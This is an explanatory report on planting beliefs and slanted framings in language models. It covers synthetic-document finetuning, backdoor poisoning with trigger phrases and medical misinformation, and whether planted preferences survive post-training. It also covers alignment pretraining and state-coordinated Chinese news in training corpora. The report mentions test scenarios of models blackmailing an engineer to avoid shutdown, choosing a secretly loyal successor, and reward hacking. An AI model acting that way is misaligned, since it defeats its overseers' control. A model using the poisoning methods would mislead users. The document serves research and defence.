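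The researchers compared the trained models with two alternatives. The first was prompting. They had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and kept the best. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits the weights linking a subject to an attribute, so that "the temperature for baking cakes" leads to 450 instead of 350.

Prompting did about as well as synthetic documents on generality, but prompted models often gave up the claim under scrutiny or in debate, which suggests that they had been following an instruction. Direct editing did badly throughout, and sometimes changed a single fact without changing anything that should follow from it. The models trained on documents kept most of their planted claims and often defended them in debates with supporting details from the invented world. Longer reasoning did not make Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model,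 give up its planted claims more often.

The probes gave a more mixed result. Ordinary probes classified most planted claims as true, whether the claims came from prompts or documents. Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained new probes to tell the two apart. These identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

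Claims that contradict basic knowledge held up much worse. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

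A framing should be at the easy end of this scale. Training documents that give the weather account of the Aldmoor flood contradict nothing the model has already learned. But that account competes with other true explanations, and Slocum and colleagues did not test such a case. Each of their claims had one true alternative, and they list beliefs about values among the things they left out.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, come closest to planting a moral judgment. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained a model on additional documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably and was more approving of its own hacks. But when later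 training taught it to exploit flawed tasks, its behaviour still deteriorated broadly. An instruction during that training that presented the hacks as acceptable prevented this.

The researchers conclude that such documents steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but unreliably when they have to override an old one. The first finding matters more for default explanations, because a default is what the assistant says. It is also some evidence that documents can change the judgments a model states, as well as the facts. The documents did not change how the model generalised from later training, but that matters more for an AI agent than for an assistant that explains the news.

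### Consistency and the standing of the source

Slocum and colleagues found that changing the people and institutions named in their training documents made no clear difference to how well a model learned the planted belief. They tried replacing the invented names with famous ones, replacing them with believable fictional ones, and removing all affiliations. This matters because a network of crude propaganda sites would have little influence, however much it published, if models learned mainly from respectable sources. Replacing technical language with lay terms did weaken the belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

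Consistency mattered much more. A separate experiment began with poor documents, which sometimes contradicted the claim, referred to it vaguely or contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly improved the results substantially, while making the documents look realistic helped much less.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) present evidence on the other side in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions and answers about them. The data also contained definitions linking an alias to a name, each preceded by one of two random strings. The first string acted as a reliable source, since its definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, and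 the second as an unreliable one, since its definitions never did.

In a second stage, the model read new definitions, each marked with one of the two strings, but no questions or answers to check them against. It learned more from those marked with the reliable string, so the earlier training had changed how much it learned from later text. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and stronger in larger models. On one test, however, a string the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The model may have learned to discount a bad source more than to favour a good one.

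The two studies probably got different results because their sources carried different information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model a perfect signal of reliability and many chances to learn it. A famous name in a generated document carries no such signal, and all of Slocum and colleagues' documents agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. In a real corpus, sources on a contested subject disagree, and some predict the rest of the corpus better than others, so learned trust might matter more. Neither group tested this on real news outlets.

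A model can also draw on pages it reads while answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse the preference.

### Frames inside the model

A model could learn the weather account of Aldmoor only as a set of phrases about Aldmoor. If it also represents the frame separately from particular wordings, training on one subject could affect how it explains another.

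Asghari and Nenno looked for such representations of two frames from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people think of the nation as a family. In the "strict father" frame, authority keeps order through discipline, while in the "nurturing parent" frame it protects and encourages. They gave Llama-3-8B a prompt that named one of the frames and asked what follows misbehaviour. The model completed it with "punishment" for the strict father and "empathy" for the nurturing parent. They then scrambled the frame's name inside the model and restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the right word back.

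The model processes text through 32 layers. Restoring states at the frame's name worked in the early layers, while restoring them at the end of the prompt worked from about the middle layers onwards. A classifier using just one of the 4,096 numbers the model computes at layer 17 could tell texts with a given frame from other texts fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of texts with the frame that it finds and the share of its picks that are correct, was about 0.8 out of 1 with one number and about 0.9 with five.

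The sample was small, with about 39 texts in each group and a fifth of them held back for testing, so each test score rests on about 16 texts. The classifier may also have picked up on vocabulary, as Asghari and Nenno acknowledge. Every strict-father text contained the word "father", and "discipline" was common too. They studied a finished model, so their results don't show that planted text can strengthen a frame.

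Churina and colleagues located their planted answers later in the network, mostly in layers 25–36 of a 36-layer model. The two studies used different models and methods, so this difference does not show that facts and frames occupy different places. When Churina and colleagues copied internal states from an unaffected model into an affected one, the right answer returned in up to 56.8% of cases.

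### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

In Slocum and colleagues' comparison, prompts produced shallower beliefs than training did. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) report in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to genuinely change a model's beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) set out to produce that effect.

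In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in a labelled slot in the prompt before each document. They wanted to teach the model to treat any claim in the slot as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about claims that were new to the model, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

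The original model scored so low mainly because, when it went along with a claim, it almost always pointed out that the claim came from the prompt. The trained model often asserted the claim outright, invented authorities for it and dismissed the true account as outdated. Internal readings of the trained model also showed fewer signs of words such as "false" or "wrong". When a user pushed back, though, the trained model abandoned the claim more often than models trained on 10,000 documents about that one claim. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped the trained model.

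If training has taught a model to use supplied text without attribution, it can be hard to tell which parts of an answer come from that text and which come from text the model learned. Sutradhar and Roger did this training deliberately, but ordinary assistants have not had it.

### How much text it takes

Very little planted text may be enough to change how a model responds. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents through the training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20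 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The other study, by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus, by replacing a small part of it with generated medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the health system where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the amount as one million of 100 billion tokens, in about 2,000 articles. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so routine testing would have missed the damage. Such tests would be even less likely to detect a slanted framing, because it can shape answers without making any of them wrong.

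| Experiment | Planted text | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 250 documents (420,000 tokens), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data | Gibberish after the trigger, normal text otherwise |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | About 2,000 articles (1 million tokens), or 0.001% of the training data | 4.8% more harmful completions |
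| Slocum and colleagues | Varied documents assuming one false claim | 2,000–10,000 documents (1–5 million tokens), in the further training of a finished model | Belief in most plausible claims; absurd claims needed more |
| Churina and colleagues | Wrong answers to 52 questions | 10%, 50% or at least 90% of the further training text | 5–9%, 27–33% or over 55% wrong answers |
| Sutradhar and Roger | One false claim in the prompt | A single statement, after training on documents about 10,000 other claims | Unattributed use of the claim up from 9% to 86% |

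The amounts are hard to compare because they are fractions of different things. Alber and colleagues' 0.001% is a share of all the training data, and the misinformation must have made up a far larger share of the data on the targeted topics. Slocum and colleagues' documents came at the end of training, with no new text contradicting them, whereas a web page in pretraining competes with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject. None of the five studies measured a default explanation. An experiment that further trained a model on 6,400 documents of scripted Chinese news comes closer to testing for slant.

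The trigger phrase appeared only in the 250 documents, so gibberish followed it every time, whether the model read 6 billion tokens of clean text or 260 billion. In terms of the Aldmoor arithmetic, q was 100% from the start and more clean data could not reduce it. This is probably a large part of why the required number of documents stayed constant, though Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The absence of competing text is also the main reason the experiment does not support the common reading that 250 documents could change what a model says about anything.

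A neutral question about a well-known subject contains no such phrase. Its words appear in thousands of other documents, most of which offer their own explanations. If 10,000 articles discuss the causes of a war, with 4,000 supporting the leading explanation and 1,000 supporting another, adding 250 documents that support the second would raise its share from 10% to 12%. Varied and consistent documents might have more influence than this simple count suggests, but they would still have a large gap to close with the leading explanation.

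The attack also had the opposite aim from seeding a framing, because a good trigger leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged so that nobody notices it. Souly and colleagues checked that their models still wrote normally without the trigger phrase. In a second experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, they also checked that similar-looking phrases had no effect. Seeding a framing is meant to change ordinary behaviour, including the answers to questions that contain no trigger. Explaining an event in a particular way is also much more complex than producing gibberish or switching language, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

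The comparison is less reassuring for obscure subjects. The name of a small company, a minor official or a recent local dispute may be almost as rare in a corpus as a random trigger phrase. If only twenty pages mention the Aldmoor bridge, 250 documents blaming the flood would make up more than nine-tenths of the documents about it. Slocum and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the claims they could not distinguish from genuine knowledge using probes were mostly about events the model had never read about. They still needed thousands of documents per claim, but they were briefly training a finished model. No one has run the equivalent test in pretraining with a framing of an obscure event.

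A planted trigger may not last. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive post-training.

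## What later training does to a framing

A base model can write in many voices, such as a press officer's when it continues a press release or an angry stranger's when it continues a forum argument. Post-training makes the assistant's voice the usual one, so a framing planted in the pretraining data affects users only if it carries over into that voice.

### Choosing a voice

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to imitate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them. Part of that character seems to exist before post-training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a pattern of activity associated with the assistant character in several models, and a very similar pattern in their base versions, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. If assistants borrow from such characters,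 a framing common in consultants' reports would probably carry over to them more easily than one common in forum arguments.

The training on example answers, called supervised fine-tuning, usually comes first. Preference training, which uses the judgments between pairs of answers, often follows. It makes the preferred kind of answer more probable, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

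new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The reward is the score the judgments give an answer, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose 50% of a model's answers attribute the Aldmoor collapse to budget cuts, 30% to bad design and 20% to the flood. Suppose also that the flood answers get a slightly different reward from the rest.

| β × reward gap for the flood | The flood | Budget cuts | Bad design |
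|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 60% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 4 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

Later training can make the same planted framing almost vanish, leave it where it was or make it nearly the only answer. This can happen even if the raters have no opinion about the bridge, because they may prefer the flood answers just for being shorter or sounding less accusing.

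Raters have a known bias that works against most planted text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers that base models already find likely, even when other answers are equally correct. In the Aldmoor case, that would favour the budget-cuts explanation. A planted framing would benefit only if it was already the most common one in the corpus.

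### Planted preferences after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to follow planted text from pretraining to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted. In one experiment the planted text was invented chats in which the assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or always got a factual comparison wrong, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. There were 50 comparisons of each kind.

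After supervised fine-tuning and preference training on ordinary data, the models still leaned towards the planted answers when asked new questions about the same pairs. The bias appeared without a trigger phrase, so it would have affected anyone who asked. This makes it more similar to a planted framing than the gibberish attacks are.

Post-training did overwrite one of the other planted behaviours, complying with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, while ordinary post-training data probably contains little about printers. The trigger phrase still often made the models' output incoherent, so the planted text had left some trace.

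Graf and colleagues repeated the product experiment in 2026 with smaller models and a newer post-training recipe. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring the first company, put 40 of them into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then instruction-tuned the models by supervised fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples, with no planted text.

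Each model's score compares the probability it gave to a test answer with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's score and that of an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size | Base model, 0.1% planted | Tuned, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.001% |
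|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +5.5 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +3.3 | +2.3 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after tuning and the largest about 14%. In the two largest models, the remaining shift is hard to tell from noise, because it no longer rises with the amount of planted text and the unpoisoned tuned models' scores range from 51.3% to 56.5%.

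The layout of the planted text also mattered. The figures above are for text laid out as a chat, with "user" and "assistant" labels. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift was almost as large before tuning (18.2 points) but disappeared afterwards (−0.3). Propaganda articles and press releases look more like the unlabelled text.

These results are only a rough guide to large assistants. The share retained generally fell as models got larger, but it was lower in the 709-million-parameter model than in the 1.3-billion one, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size on planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different post-training data, which may explain why one found more persistence. The planted text was also unusually repetitive. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at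 the 0.1% rate each of the 40 examples must have appeared roughly 20,000 times. Models learn more from varied documents than from copies, and the effect of varied documents might last longer.

Brand preferences may also be easier to remove than explanations. Assistants commonly learn to answer "Citroën or Renault?" by saying that both have strengths and the choice depends on the buyer. This training would cancel a planted preference even if nobody knew the preference was there. But someone who asks why a bridge fell expects a cause, so the assistant still has to pick one.

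### Does removal require complete retraining?

Graf and colleagues write that dealing with poisoned pretraining data "may require retraining models from scratch". Their experiment suggests that other methods can also work, since ordinary instruction tuning removed 86% of the shift in their largest model without targeting it. A new model trained on the same corpus would learn the same framing unless the developer first found and removed the planted text.

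Deliberately correcting a framing can take very little text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with over 100 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about an invented shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that put profit first reduced this to 13%.

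The 164 examples changed the model's decisions, but it still recited the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A default explanation is a statement rather than a decision, so this experiment is weaker evidence that a few examples could remove a framing than the drop from 90% to 13% suggests. Examples of explanations might work better than examples of decisions, but Baines and colleagues did not try them.

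Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training could remove a model's opinions. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two sets of answers. The models' answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. The researchers then trained each model again on new mixtures, using several methods.

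A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture restored balance in all eleven. Direct preference optimization, a widely used form of preference training, did much less. With an even mixture, the models stayed close to where they had started, and a strong leaning disappeared only when the new data clearly favoured the other party. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture. Reinforcement learning samples several answers from the model and strengthens those that score best, so it has few alternatives to strengthen when the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

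Even a successful correction may leave the old preference in the model. Liu and colleagues partly undid the weight changes from the last stage of training. When that stage had reversed a model's leaning, the model returned to its earlier side on 48–59% of the questions it had been answering the new way. When the last stage had agreed with earlier training, at most 1% of answers changed. Developers can therefore change what an assistant says without completely retraining it, but cheaper methods may suppress a framing without erasing it. A company that later adapts the model for its own use could then bring the framing back by accident.

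### A dominant framing or only less variety

Post-training often makes a model's answers more alike, which could turn a leading framing into the only one. But the answers may become more alike in wording without converging on one framing. Twenty answers about Aldmoor could be worded almost identically and still divide the blame in different ways, or they could all blame the flood in very different words.

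Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in answers from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt and used another model to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two finished assistants kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's variety in meaning. Their vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's, which means their answers used different words for much the same content.

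The version that reasons before answering had a loss of 78% on questions about contested values. But its answers to those questions still often contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether it was expressing several views or being inconsistent. Contradictions were less common in the version that answers directly, so it probably lost some range of opinion as well as of wording. The researchers did not record which opinions remained.

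How much variety a model loses depends heavily on the example answers used in fine-tuning. The reasoning version learned from the output of only two other models and lost 62% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning. The direct version, which had examples from more sources, was 38% less varied than the base model after that stage. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the narrowing to fine-tuning data that is less varied than the pretraining corpus. Narrowing is not inevitable, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out too varied and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

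Some of the narrowing is unrelated to opinions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where the answers should have been evenly spread. A model that can't choose evenly among equivalent options may also repeat one explanation far more often than its training text would justify.

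Dierking and colleagues come closest to showing a framing become a model's default. They call it "default collapse" when a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, whether openly or through choices such as which views to mention. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one individualist and one collectivist. They trained three models towards one side of six such divides, then towards the other.

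With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training data. They did so even when the base model had leaned the other way, and the effect extended to subjects left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. By the end of training, the models also mostly failed to take the other side when told to, and in most of these failures they could not recognise which answer belonged to that side. A little extra training on recognition restored Llama-3.1's ability to switch sides from near zero to over 90%, while its default mostly stayed the same.

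The training data in that experiment was deliberately one-sided, but most real data is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that mixed data can have a similar but milder effect. On the questions covered in training, all their methods made the majority opinion more common in the model's answers than in the data. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers roughly matched the proportions in the data.

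They also found that a leaning can spread without any text about the subject. They had models with known leanings answer 5,000 maths, general-knowledge or common-sense questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards the first models' political, religious and educational leanings. Developers often train models on other models' output, as Olmo 3's developers did, so a framing might pass from one company's assistant to another's in the same way.

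This is evidence that a view can become dominant when the post-training data favours it. The view did not come from planted pretraining text in either study. The missing experiment is to plant a minority framing in pretraining data, then count how often each framing appears before and after ordinary preference training.

### Framings that developers place themselves

Developers also plant text, mainly to influence how a model behaves and describes itself. Statements about an assistant can be enough to change a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many versions of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had been given no examples of such replies.

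In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the web's many stories about dangerous AI make models behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus generated documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents generated for one model and well in those for the other.

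The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which it was an AI assistant choosing between a good and a bad action. In one, it could build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to its own goals. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not those in the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
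|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding favourable documents worked better than removing unfavourable ones, and the effect lasted. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with favourable documents made the bad choice in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only near the end of training gave most of this benefit. With a tenth as many documents, added in the last 1% of training, the finished model's rate of bad choices was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout.

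The lasting effect of the unfavourable documents depended on when they were added to training. Adding them only late could increase bad choices even after post-training. But the model trained on them throughout ended up making fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so the effect of planted text on a base model does not reliably predict even the direction of its effect on the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The study also used fairly small models and had them choose between two written options, so it measured which conduct a model predicts for an AI assistant rather than how it would describe itself in a conversation.

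In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. In a test where a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

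Baines and colleagues found the effects of such documents much more fragile, probably because some of their later training contradicted the documents. In the Anthropic runs, the later training supported the documents by rewarding harmless behaviour. Later training would neither support nor contradict most framings planted by outsiders, since few post-training examples deal with any particular bridge or war.

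Documents about a constitution and planted propaganda work by the same mechanism, but one difference is disclosure. Anthropic published its full constitution in January 2026 and disclosed that Claude uses it to generate training data. One reason it gave for publishing was that readers could then tell intended behaviour from unintended. Tice and colleagues released their documents and models. When seeding is covert, users have nothing to compare an answer with, and the developer may not know about the seeding either.

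The purpose usually differs too. The constitution documents are meant to change how Claude behaves, whereas someone who seeds a framing of a war wants to change what readers think about it. But a company could use the same technique to plant a flattering account of itself or a hostile account of AI regulation. Publishing a constitution would not rule that out, because the constitution does not list the documents generated from it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, describes shaping a model's character as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Outsiders therefore mostly have to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

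## State-controlled media in training data

Researchers invented most of the planted text in the experiments above, but governments have published slanted news in bulk for decades, much of it free to read and easy to crawl. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tried to trace such text from newspapers into training corpora and then into the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. They ran six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. They acknowledge that none is decisive alone, so their case depends on how well the results fit together.

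The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government scripts or curates. Their collection contained 530,694 articles that Chinese party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The team's earlier work had traced these articles to scripts from the central government. The other 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department, to teach Xi Jinping Thought.

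### Scripted news in an open corpus

For the first study, the team searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences and counted two as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

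More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The rates for individual subjects are more important for an assistant's explanations than the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Most matched pages shared passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it, and many combined unrelated items on one page. Waight and colleagues think that some of this text came from newspapers that had to carry the scripts, but that more of it consists of standard official phrases that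 have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every known state outlet would therefore remove only a small share of the matched documents.

The 1.64% is the share of pages with substantial overlap, so it overstates how much of the corpus the state wrote word for word. But it probably understates the state's wider influence, because the collection covers only two channels. When the team matched a sample of the corpus against 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and about 90,000 television news transcripts, they found higher rates.

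*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts state-produced news by matching text but counts Wikipedia by web address (0.04% of documents), so it misses Wikipedia articles that other sites have copied. When the researchers made the fairer comparison by matching Wikipedia's text as well, 0.13% of the corpus overlapped with it, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common.

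### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated text in their models. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often it produced a near copy of the last ten. Three OpenAI models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the corpus.

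The comparison phrases were more predictable than the state-coordinated ones, although slogans might also be easy to guess. One slogan urges people to strengthen the "Four Confidences" and achieve the "Two Upholds", and a model could learn that formula from any site that quotes it. The comparison phrases included website disclaimers, such as the statement that reposting an article does not imply endorsement. In a large sample of Chinese web text, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, against 6% of the state-coordinated ones.

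To test whether the models had memorized whole articles rather than just slogans, the team took random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that had each appeared in at least thirty newspapers on the same day. Between them, the five models completed 37 different passages. Four of the models reproduced Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a passenger plane caught fire in Moscow. Diplomatic condolences are formulaic, as slogans are, but some of the other passages were far more specific. Like DFRLab's test with the RT article, this test provides good evidence of what a model was trained on, but not of how it answers ordinary questions.

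### Further training on scripted news

The third study is the only one in which the team changed what a model learned from. They used Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on 64,000 further examples of one of these kinds:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
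- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that overlapped with state-coordinated text

Every copy, along with a base model given no extra Chinese text, then received the same instruction training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with the base model's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese.

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. Those examples contained at most about 3.3 million tokens, roughly what Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a single claim. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so.

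The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer tone counts as much as a reversed verdict. The team therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own for whether it reflected well on its subject. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

The shift was strongest in Chinese. It also carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent to Korean. Answers in English changed somewhat too. Translating the instruction data into Chinese weakened the effect, which suggests that post-training in a language can offset some of what a model has learned from news in that language. The main result also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

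One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers objected that commercial models are trained on propaganda mixed with neutral and critical text, while this small model was trained on almost nothing but propaganda. The researchers replied that instruction training followed the scripted articles, but they agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce the real conditions. They also note that text used late in training tends to have more influence. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it does so more than other news on similar topics, but it cannot show how much scripted news has shifted ChatGPT's answers.

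### "Is China an autocracy?"

Waight and colleagues give one set of answers in full, translated from Chinese. The last column of the table shows the basis for each answer's classification of the country.

| Further training | Answer | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds concentrated power. | Where power lies |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes. China is a unitary state whose government the Communist Party leads. | Who governs |
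| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. China is a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" political system. | The formal structure of the state |
| Scripted news | No. China's socialist system is a form of democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy". | Whom the system is supposed to represent |

The base model's answer defines autocracy by how concentrated power is. The answer from the model trained on scripted news instead defines a country as democratic if its system expresses the people's will, and describes the socialist system as doing so. This definition is compatible with power being concentrated and one party governing, so someone could accept every fact in the base model's answer and still reach the other model's conclusion by adopting its definition of democracy.

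In Entman's terms, the answers differ mainly in how they define the problem, and the moral judgment changes with it. The first answer presents concentrated power as the central fact, while the last leaves it out. Many political scientists would call the last answer's conclusion plainly false, but a fact-checker who wanted to rebut it would have to argue about what "democracy" means. The unscripted-news answer is easier to check because it also mentions a separation of party and government.

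The researchers chose this example as an illustration, and the models' answers did not always follow the same pattern. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and wrongly described the electoral system as multi-party. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news also described the elections as fair, but added that the government may influence the results and that many of the rules are unfair.

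The study's main measure does not distinguish between these changes. It records which answer is more favourable, and a new definition, a false claim, an omission or a more positive adjective can each make an answer more favourable. The researchers did not count how many answers had a different framing.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translating the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know each answer's original language, chose the one in each pair that reflected better on its subject.

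They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries and their leaders. The team had registered the design in advance, which left less room to select questions that happened to give the expected result.

An extended version of the test covered four models and used a language model as judge. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one 68.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet, 72.6% with GPT-3.5, 84.0% with GPT-4o and 88.2% with Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the more capable model from each company. For several models, answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. This fits with Chinese state media's habit of defending friendly governments, though the study did not test that explanation.

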